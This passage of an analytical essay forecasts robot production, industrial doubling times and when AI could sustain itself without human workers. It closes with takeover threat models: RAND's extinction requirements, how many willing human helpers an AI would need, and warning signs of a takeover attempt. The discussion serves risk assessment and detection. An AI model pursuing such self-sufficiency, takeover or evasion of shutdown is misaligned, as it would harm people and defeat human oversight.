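That last condition matters because a breakthrough in dexterity might well depend on complex hands. The reducers for 15 million simple humanoids would be enough for fewer than 5 million humanoids that need 72 each. If grippers are good enough, as they were for most of Holson's tasks, the higher numbers would be more realistic.

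Even if 10 million robots each worked around the clock and replaced four full-time workers, they would do the work of only 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so solving dexterity could transform some industries in the first three years but could not replace most manual labour.

### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to make more robots, because it would matter only once many capable robots were in use. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, is mainly about this effect. The title refers to a feedback loop in which robots build factories, the factories produce more and better robots, and those robots build more factories. A large set of machines, many of them perhaps humanoid at first, would together make all the parts for more such machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

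They expect this stage to follow AI-directed human labour, and they measure its speed by the robot doubling time, the time in which the stock of robots doubles. The last doubling took six years. To estimate how fast it could be, they imagine humanoids that cost $100,000 and can do any physical task a person can. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might do three times as much work because it works day and night, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the most productive people work. Its labour would then be worth $240,000 a year, and it would pay for its own construction in

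$100,000 / $240,000 per year = 0.42 years, or about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then correct this figure, mainly because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. A company can normally spread that cost over about ten years of production. But if the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, so each year's production would have to cover the full cost of new factories. Building a factory in weeks also costs more than building it in a year or two. These problems become small at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years. They then halve this estimate to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay might account for half the cost of a robot.

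They put more weight on a second method, which compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. Both methods depend on rough guesses about how much AI would help, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The note is also inconsistent, since a passage in its appendix puts the first doublings at "a few years".

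Payback time is an imperfect guide to doubling time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate of under six months, but points out that outside investors could pay for new robots before the existing ones have earned enough to buy more. The number of robots could then grow faster than the payback time suggests. But the $240,000 figure is based on today's wages. If millions of robots cut the price of manual work to a quarter of its current level, payback would take 20 months.

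The estimate also depends heavily on dexterity. A robot that worked day and night at a third of an average worker's speed, about the best that robots typically manage today, would earn only $40,000 a year. It would take two and a half years to pay for itself even if it never broke down.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to grow at an accelerating rate, because industries usually cut their costs as they produce more. From experience in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

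Such acceleration can't continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction as a rough limit. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days. These examples show that physics allows very fast reproduction, but not that engineers could soon design an industry that matches it.

### Binder's calculation

In August 2026, Binder reached a similar doubling time by a different method. He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity an aluminium smelter buys for each dollar of metal it sells. He combined these with tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work.

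*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of his technical articles, gives the mathematics. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. Ax is the materials and services the industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and Kx is the stock of machines and buildings they need. If nobody consumes anything, everything left over becomes new capital, and the economy grows at a rate g for which

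x − Ax − Dx = gKx

An economy grows fastest when every industry expands at the same rate and none runs short of inputs. Suppose there were only one industry, and each $100 machine produced $100 of goods a year. If $30 of that went to materials and $10 to repairs and replacements, $60 would be left for new machines. The stock of machines would grow at a continuous rate of 60% a year and double in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

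Binder's result for about 400 industries is almost the same. The table shows how it changes with his assumptions.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency levels and people consume nothing | 1.2 years |
| The same, but machines never stop | 9 months |
| Emergency levels, with consumption set by a standard model of saving | 2.2 years |
| Factories keep today's hours, and robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected | Just over 2 years |
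| Industries redesign their methods for very cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

The first three rows allow for construction delays and costlier mining, but the fourth does not. The last row, from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, is more speculative, partly because it assumes factories could return to production methods from as early as 1947, which used more labour and less machinery.

Today's economy grows far more slowly than one staffed by robots could, because there would be no one to work in extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the labor shortage. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. The economy he models still takes about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of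 what has to double, and power plants, steel mills and buildings take much longer to pay for themselves.

The yearly doubling also wouldn't start at once, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few machine tools, and would first have to change what it produces. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder measures the economy's size by its output of electricity and other utilities. With realistic delays and saving, this output takes four to five years to double the first time, but only about two more to double again. The robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. That is broadly compatible with Epoch's estimates, although Binder's model omits the initial wait for the first robot factories.

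### Whether cognitive skill is enough

Both estimates assume that AI could operate machines about as well as people do. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could do this, because those jobs require it to work in real time, reason about space and predict how objects will behave. He thinks those skills are enough to run a robot. People already do skilled work with remote-controlled machines, so he concludes that what robots lack is better control.

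The argument partly depends on how he defines the AI. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI system that can do every remote job can operate robots by definition. But this doesn't show that robots would become dexterous soon after AI automated office work. An AI system might do the work of programmers and mathematicians for years before it could steer a robot well. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to come later, partly because data about them is expensive to collect.

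The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By Binder's own account, AI models already write original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Yet general models that control robots directly still fail at most precise tasks that involve a lot of contact. In Binder's favour, GPT-6 Astra became very reliable at inserting a tube once it had touch readings. General models therefore seem to have some of the necessary skill, but they are much less reliable at these tasks than at mathematics.

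Binder suggests that factories could reduce the need for dexterity by attaching tools directly to robot arms instead of having robot fingers hold them, much as Amazon redesigned its warehouse equipment. This works best for tasks that repeat in a fixed place. But buildings and other structures make up about half the capital in his calculation, and a construction site changes every day. In February 2026, robots couldn't yet assemble unfamiliar flat-pack furniture. His growth rate therefore depends heavily on a kind of work that robots still do poorly.

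*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a more theoretical objection. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can be very hard for machines. The paper proves that people will keep doing an essential physical task if automating it would take more computing power than the world will ever have. The objection depends on physical skill needing vast amounts of computing, and there is little sign that it does. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folds laundry with a network of about 5 billion parameters. Scarce training data and unreliable hands look like more serious obstacles.

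### One task in twenty

Perhaps robots will learn almost everything, but not quite. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. The workers who used to do the other 19 could switch to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. In general, if a fraction f of the work needs people, production can grow by a factor of

1/f

If f is 5%, the limit is 20 times the economy's starting size, and an economy that doubled every year would reach it in about 4.3 years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the number of workers or their productivity. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

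In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so a few remaining tasks can keep total production finite even if the automated tasks have unlimited output. They call such tasks weak links. Their model is compatible with Binder's example because it implies only that production has a limit, which could be 20 times today's output.

Freed workers can do the remaining work if it is easy to learn and many people can do it at once. Picking up dropped items in a warehouse meets both conditions, and connecting cables in awkward places might too, especially if an AI system guided each worker. Most people already have the dexterity that robots lack, so Binder's argument is stronger for physical tasks than for work that needs rare expertise.

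Long training times could slow growth if some jobs still require people. Suppose people still had to do all high-voltage electrical work, and new electricians needed three years of training. An economy that doubled every year would need eight times as many electricians by the time the first trainees finished. Until then, the shortage would hold back growth unless AI could shorten the training or let each electrician do much more. Workers may also live far from the new factories or not want the jobs.

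The one-in-20 figure could also be misleading, because tasks don't take equal amounts of time. A fast-growing economy would do far more construction and machine repair than today's. If the remaining tasks took up 5% of all working hours today but 15% in that economy, production could grow less than sevenfold before the economy ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in under three years, leaving much less time to automate those tasks.

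### Kokotajlo's robot economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an even faster build-out if AI becomes superintelligent first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he said he thinks the AI's owners would buy or convert car factories, because cars and robots use similar materials and components. At first, millions of people would work in special economic zones under AI direction. Robots would then take over most of the work and build mines, machine tools and more factories. According to Rodriguez's summary, this could create a robot economy in months.

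Kokotajlo also says that a fully automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, or possibly every few hours, because grass and algae do. He presents this as an upper bound and expects growth to start much more slowly. Like Davidson and Hadshar's animal examples, these show what physics permits, but an automated economy would also have to make complex products such as computer chips.

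The first steps of his scenario seem reasonable, but "months" looks too fast for all of it. Converting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months today, and parts would be harder to supply than factory buildings. According to Denain and Rivière, humanoid factories need about as much floor space per unit as car factories do. A plant with 5 million square feet could therefore make about 450,000 simple humanoids a year. It would use 2.7 million planetary reducers, or 90% of current world production, so a second plant would have to wait for new reducer factories.

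Superintelligent managers might shorten these delays by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts or by finding faster ways to make them. Epoch assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, so its estimates exclude this possibility. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far extra intelligence can speed up physical work, for which there is little direct evidence.

### Construction, materials and regulation

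Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, because capital in an unfinished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy multiplies. In a simple version of Binder's model, where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years, the actual growth rate r satisfies

r = a × e^(−rL)

The effective delay is about half the building time, since builders don't use all the materials on the first day. The table gives the resulting doubling times.

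| Time to build a factory | a = 1 per year | a = 2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 15 months | 10 months |

In this model, growth can still be rapid despite delays, but doubling every few weeks becomes very hard. Even if machines became twice as productive, two-year building times would keep the doubling time at ten months.

Supply chains are harder to assess, because a shortage of one part can go unnoticed in a large industry. A commenter on Binder's first technical article suggested that advanced computer chips might be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chip factories make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, so it could afford to build many more of them, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. His answer addresses cost better than time, since money doesn't always speed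 up a complex industry with long lead times.

Scarce natural resources look like a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Oil is the main exception, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could still double in a little under two years.

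Governments could slow growth more than shortages would. Binder doubts they could stop it, because robot factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and countries that refused would fall behind economically and militarily. This competition is strong, but a country that welcomes robot factories also needs parts and machines from elsewhere. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so China could slow other countries' expansion for a few years by restricting exports.

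*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion than Binder. It reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but considered high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate. Binder's fastest estimates assume that builders never wait for a permit. A year's wait before construction of each new factory would not tie up much capital, but early in a build-out that doubled every year, it would halve the number of robots at any given date.

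## Whether AI could sustain itself without people

Even an economy that doubled every year would depend on people if they still had to do a few essential tasks. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a milestone at which AI would no longer depend on people. A population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

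Even to keep running without people, AI systems would need robots to do a lot of physical work, maintaining the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AI systems could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips, and build data centres and power plants. Eventually they would also have to replace scarce materials and protect themselves against threats such as geomagnetic storms.

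Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working too. An AI system that misjudged its own abilities, or didn't care whether it survived, might still kill everyone before it was self-sufficient.

The definition counts only what companies have deployed. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, there might be no robots in place when the people died. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag behind what AI can do by more than a couple of years, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can. She seems too confident about the last few jobs. If five technicians at a large data centre cost $500,000 a year in total, replacing them would save very little compared with the cost of the building, so the owner might keep them long after robots could do the work.

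### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of a sector into three stages, based on what would happen to output if people stopped working in that sector.

| Stage | Effect of removing all the people | Cotra's rough timing for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls drastically, but not to zero | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
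| Parity | Output falls less than it would without the AI systems | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within a year of parity |

Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Losing all machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but there would be no harvest at all without people, because no tractor runs a farm by itself. Chess has reached the last stage, since a human partner can only slow a chess program down or make it play worse.

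Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers, and power plants. Her timings imply supremacy in research by about 2031. She expects the resulting AI systems to learn new skills, such as controlling robots and running a mine, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mostly depend on building enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. With people's help building the first robots, it might then take over the whole process of making more AI within a year or two.

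The step from research to physical skill is the least certain part of this forecast, because general models are still much better at mathematics than at precise manipulation.

Self-sufficiency is close to adequacy in production, but slightly stricter. Adequacy requires only that machines produce something by themselves, while a population survives only if production keeps up with losses. If S chips are in use and a fraction d of them fail each year, the machines have to make at least

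d × S

new chips a year. If a fifth fail each year, that is 20 for every 100 in use. The same applies to robots, transformers and everything else that wears out.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible within five years. In their 2026 debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

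Cotra and Lee disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Both consider it possible that AI will have the cognitive abilities it needs within ten years, but Lee doubts that there will be enough capable robots for it to control. Cotra answers that if today's humanoids lack only better control, then useful bodies are already in production and the question is how many AI would need. The experiments on touch partly support her, since the same grippers perform much better with better control policies, but they don't show how long the hardware lasts.

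Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities and a stock of 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones. He bases this partly on Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee guesses that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

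Factories might produce robots faster than he expects. Denain and Rivière thought production of 5 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030 if a breakthrough came at the end of 2027. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2034 and a billion in 2037, about seven and ten years after the breakthrough. But this assumes that buyers want that many robots and that the robots don't wear out, and Starship's experience gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

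### Robots that repair robots

A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee thinks humanoids are a long way from that durability, and that matching it might take radically different technology. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Engineers can make planes that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Lee accepts, however, that if an AI population needed only a thousand bodies, it could keep operating despite weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing them.

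Whether a larger population could do so depends on how much work each breakdown causes. Suppose a robot works T hours between breakdowns, and each breakdown takes R hours of robot labour, including the labour of making the spare part. The share of the robots' time left for other work is

1 − R/T

A robot that breaks down weekly and works 20 hours a day has a T of 140 hours. If R is 14 hours, the robots still have 90% of their time for other work. If R is 105 hours, they have 25%, and if R is more than 140 hours, they can't maintain themselves. Frequent breakdowns are therefore tolerable if repairs are quick and parts are easy to make. A hand that needs a specialised motor from a distant factory would be a much bigger problem than one that fails often but has simple joints.

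Engineers designing orbital data centres must plan for repairs without technicians nearby. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows for 323 to 349 standard maintenance operations per megawatt each year, or nearly one a day, and roughly 3 to 4 tonnes of replacement hardware. Dedicated machines and supervised or remote-controlled robots would do the routine work. Visiting robotic vehicles would bring heavy tools and replace broken robots.

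The study lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies engineers still have to develop. Its design for a gigawatt of computing also includes warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff, so it keeps people away from the machines but still needs them elsewhere. However, the data centre was designed to be affordable, and its designers were not trying to make it run without people.

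### What people do in a data centre

Data centres on Earth are a good test of Cotra's forecast, because their owners have money, technical skill and a reason to automate. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which monitoring systems detect a fault and alert staff, who must be on site to see what happened. Staff also replace backup batteries, generators, servers and switches before they fail.

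Many faults can be repaired without hands. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports how often Facebook's software repaired network devices in April 2018 without calling a technician. For work that does need hands, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, trained an arm with a two-finger gripper to unplug a fibre-optic cable, clean its end and plug it back in. A Microsoft team that wants data centres to maintain themselves describes robots on its web page, *CRAFT*, that handle cables and transceivers, the small plug-in devices that convert between electrical and optical signals.

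| Work | Evidence that machines can do it |
|---|---|
| Fixing faults in network devices | Software fixed over 99% of failures in two kinds of switch and 75% in core devices |
| Removing and reinserting one cable | 76% success in 48 attempts |
| Replacing all the connectors on a switch | A robot did this on one kind of switch, with no published success rate |
| Inserting a transceiver among tangled cables | Two robot arms did this in a laboratory |
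| Replacing servers, batteries and generators | Technicians usually do this |

The 76% overstates how well the robot would do in a real rack. He and colleagues left every other port empty because their gripper was too clumsy to work between tightly packed connectors. In a real rack, cables can be less than a millimetre apart, and a robot that pulled out one cable might disconnect its neighbour. Microsoft addresses this problem by replacing finger dexterity with a simple tool modelled on chopsticks. One arm slides the tool between the cables to open a gap, and the other arm inserts the transceiver.

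Commercial data centres also have stricter requirements than a self-sufficient AI population would. He and colleagues cite a target of more than 99.99% uptime, which allows less than 53 minutes of downtime a year. AI systems without customers could accept far more downtime. A robot that sometimes disconnected the wrong server might be useless to a company but still good enough to keep the AI systems running, provided it eventually fixed its mistakes.

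Network cables are also only a small part of the problem. A data centre with perfect robots would still stop when the power failed or when it ran out of spare parts, such as switches, which Facebook's software couldn't make.

### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee's best argument about spare parts concerns chips. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know has never been written down. In Taiwan, for example, thousands of people each know the settings and problems of particular machines.

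Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee questions the profits because he suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine work, and that people remain mainly to fix machines. Cotra answers that the profit would come from expanding production, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, can't build capacity fast enough. If a shortage of experts is part of the reason, a company that could copy their skills would earn far more than their salaries.

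This seems right about incentives, but it doesn't show that companies would capture all the knowledge. A technician's manual adjustments to a machine may go unrecorded unless somebody decides to measure them. Experiments could also be slow. If a batch of chips took three months to pass through the factory, AI systems that learned only from finished chips would get four rounds of trial and error a year. They could test many settings in parallel and inspect wafers between steps, but reasoning alone wouldn't eliminate the wait.

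Existing chips would have to last until the factories restarted. If 10% failed each year and nobody made more, about 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after 20. AI systems would therefore be unlikely to survive the decades-long delay Lee describes, but could easily survive a delay of two or three years. A large stock of spare chips would give them more time to learn, as long as the robots and power plants also kept working.

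### Someone at every mine

Lee also points out that the remaining manual tasks are widely scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be at that mine for the other 1%.

The calculation that production could grow 20-fold while people do one task in 20 assumes that workers can move to wherever they are most useful. This assumption fails when the tasks are scattered across many sites. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site at all times takes at least four people working 40 hours a week. Doing this at 100,000 sites would take over 400,000 people, even if each site had only ten minutes of work a day. If each team drove between ten nearby sites, the number would fall by 90%, but faults would usually take longer to fix.

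Lee thinks an AI civilisation would need tens of millions of people for such tasks. Cotra suggests that it might need millions of bodies, but that only thousands would have to be human. She expects general-purpose robots to handle the variety of tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

The disagreement is partly about which industries have to survive. AI systems wouldn't need farms, hospitals or most shops, and a small population of them could close the mines that are hardest to run. But the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, notes that chips and power are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A chip factory buys chemicals and replacement parts from other industries, which have suppliers of their own.

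### Routes without humanlike robots

AI systems might become self-sufficient without robot hands that match human ones. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might eventually replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If this happened, forecasts of robotic dexterity would be little help in predicting when AI will stop needing people.

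Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. Cotra says only that it is hard to give this route a very low probability, which is a reason to be uncertain about the date rather than to expect an early one.

The development work would also require manual work at first. But as long as people or ordinary laboratory machines could do that work, poor robotic dexterity would slow this route much less than it would slow a humanoid workforce.

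### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production chain and estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Researchers would then track how many people AI still depends on. She guesses the number is currently in the tens of millions.

The number of human workers AI systems need matters well before it reaches zero, because people can work for them willingly or under threat. Suppose one person in 10,000 would willingly help AI systems take over. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800,000 helpers. That would be far too few if the AI systems needed 10 million workers, but more than enough if they needed 100,000, provided the helpers had the right skills and could reach the right places.

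People's power to stop AI by refusing to work depends as much on the skills it needs as on the number of people it needs. A thousand specific chip engineers could stop an AI that relied on them, but if it needed only a thousand healthy adults who could follow instructions through an earpiece, each of them would be easy to replace. Lee expects that AI could run a society through such instructions a decade or more before robots could do everything, provided that people were willing to obey.

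The estimate would also depend on the period it covers. A data centre might run for a week with nobody inside, but not for ten years. Its owner could test a short period by locking the doors for a month and recording what broke. Nobody can test a decade in the same way, and some skills are needed only when a rare part fails. Cotra expects a time when most of the work is automated and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

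Cotra and Lee both name developments that would change their minds. Cotra would expect AI to become self-sufficient later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if neither specialised nor general robots took over more of the production chain. Lee would expect it sooner if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. If companies instead relied on specialised robots working alongside people, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Humanoid shipments in 2026 have grown fast enough to be slight evidence against his view, but most of those robots do no manual work.

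### RAND's four requirements

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate global warming, without assessing whether it would try.

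One analysis found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It couldn't rule out disease, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Warming could make the planet uninhabitable if AI secretly arranged the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases.

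The team concluded that AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. The last is required because the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

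In the disease scenario, AI would have to meet this requirement long before the last person died. Technicians would fall ill or stay at home early in a pandemic. From then on, AI would have to run its own power plants and data centres while also searching for survivors, mostly with robots already in place. Cotra's decision to count only deployed systems therefore suits this scenario well.

The requirement that AI be able to survive without human maintainers is less convincing for greenhouse gases, which would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If AI released enough of them, the planet would keep warming after the AI stopped working. The Sociable lists only three minimum requirements for this scenario, and survival without maintainers isn't one of them. A lack of capable robots therefore gives AI systems that want to survive a reason not to kill everyone, but it may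 not stop a system or user that doesn't care about surviving.

### Takeover before self-sufficiency

AI systems could also take control while people still did the physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It notes that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, AI systems could take their time becoming self-sufficient and hire people in the meantime.

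The comparison supports the claim that conquest requires far fewer deaths than extinction. It is weaker evidence that AI could conquer anyone, because the Germans had an army in the Netherlands that could enforce the surrender. To enforce one without robots, AI systems would need human soldiers and police, or weapons that worked without human operators.

Cotra agrees that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and she thinks nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. It lists the abilities in which AI would have to improve a great deal, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and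 resisting shutdown, but the list doesn't include manual dexterity.

Forecasts of dexterity help show how long AI systems would need people after a takeover, though they are a poor guide to when a takeover might become possible. If AI took control in 2035 and Lee's median were right, it would depend on human workers for about four decades. If Cotra were right, that period might be a year or less. During that time, AI systems that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep enough people alive, and workers with rare skills would have some power to bargain or refuse. Neither would guarantee that people were free or well treated.

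Cotra also thinks the concept can help detect a takeover attempt. An AI system that tried to seize control today would need to become less dependent on people, so investigators could work out what steps this would require and look for signs of them. Secret purchases of robots, spare chips or power equipment would be more suspicious than the same purchases by a company that could explain them.
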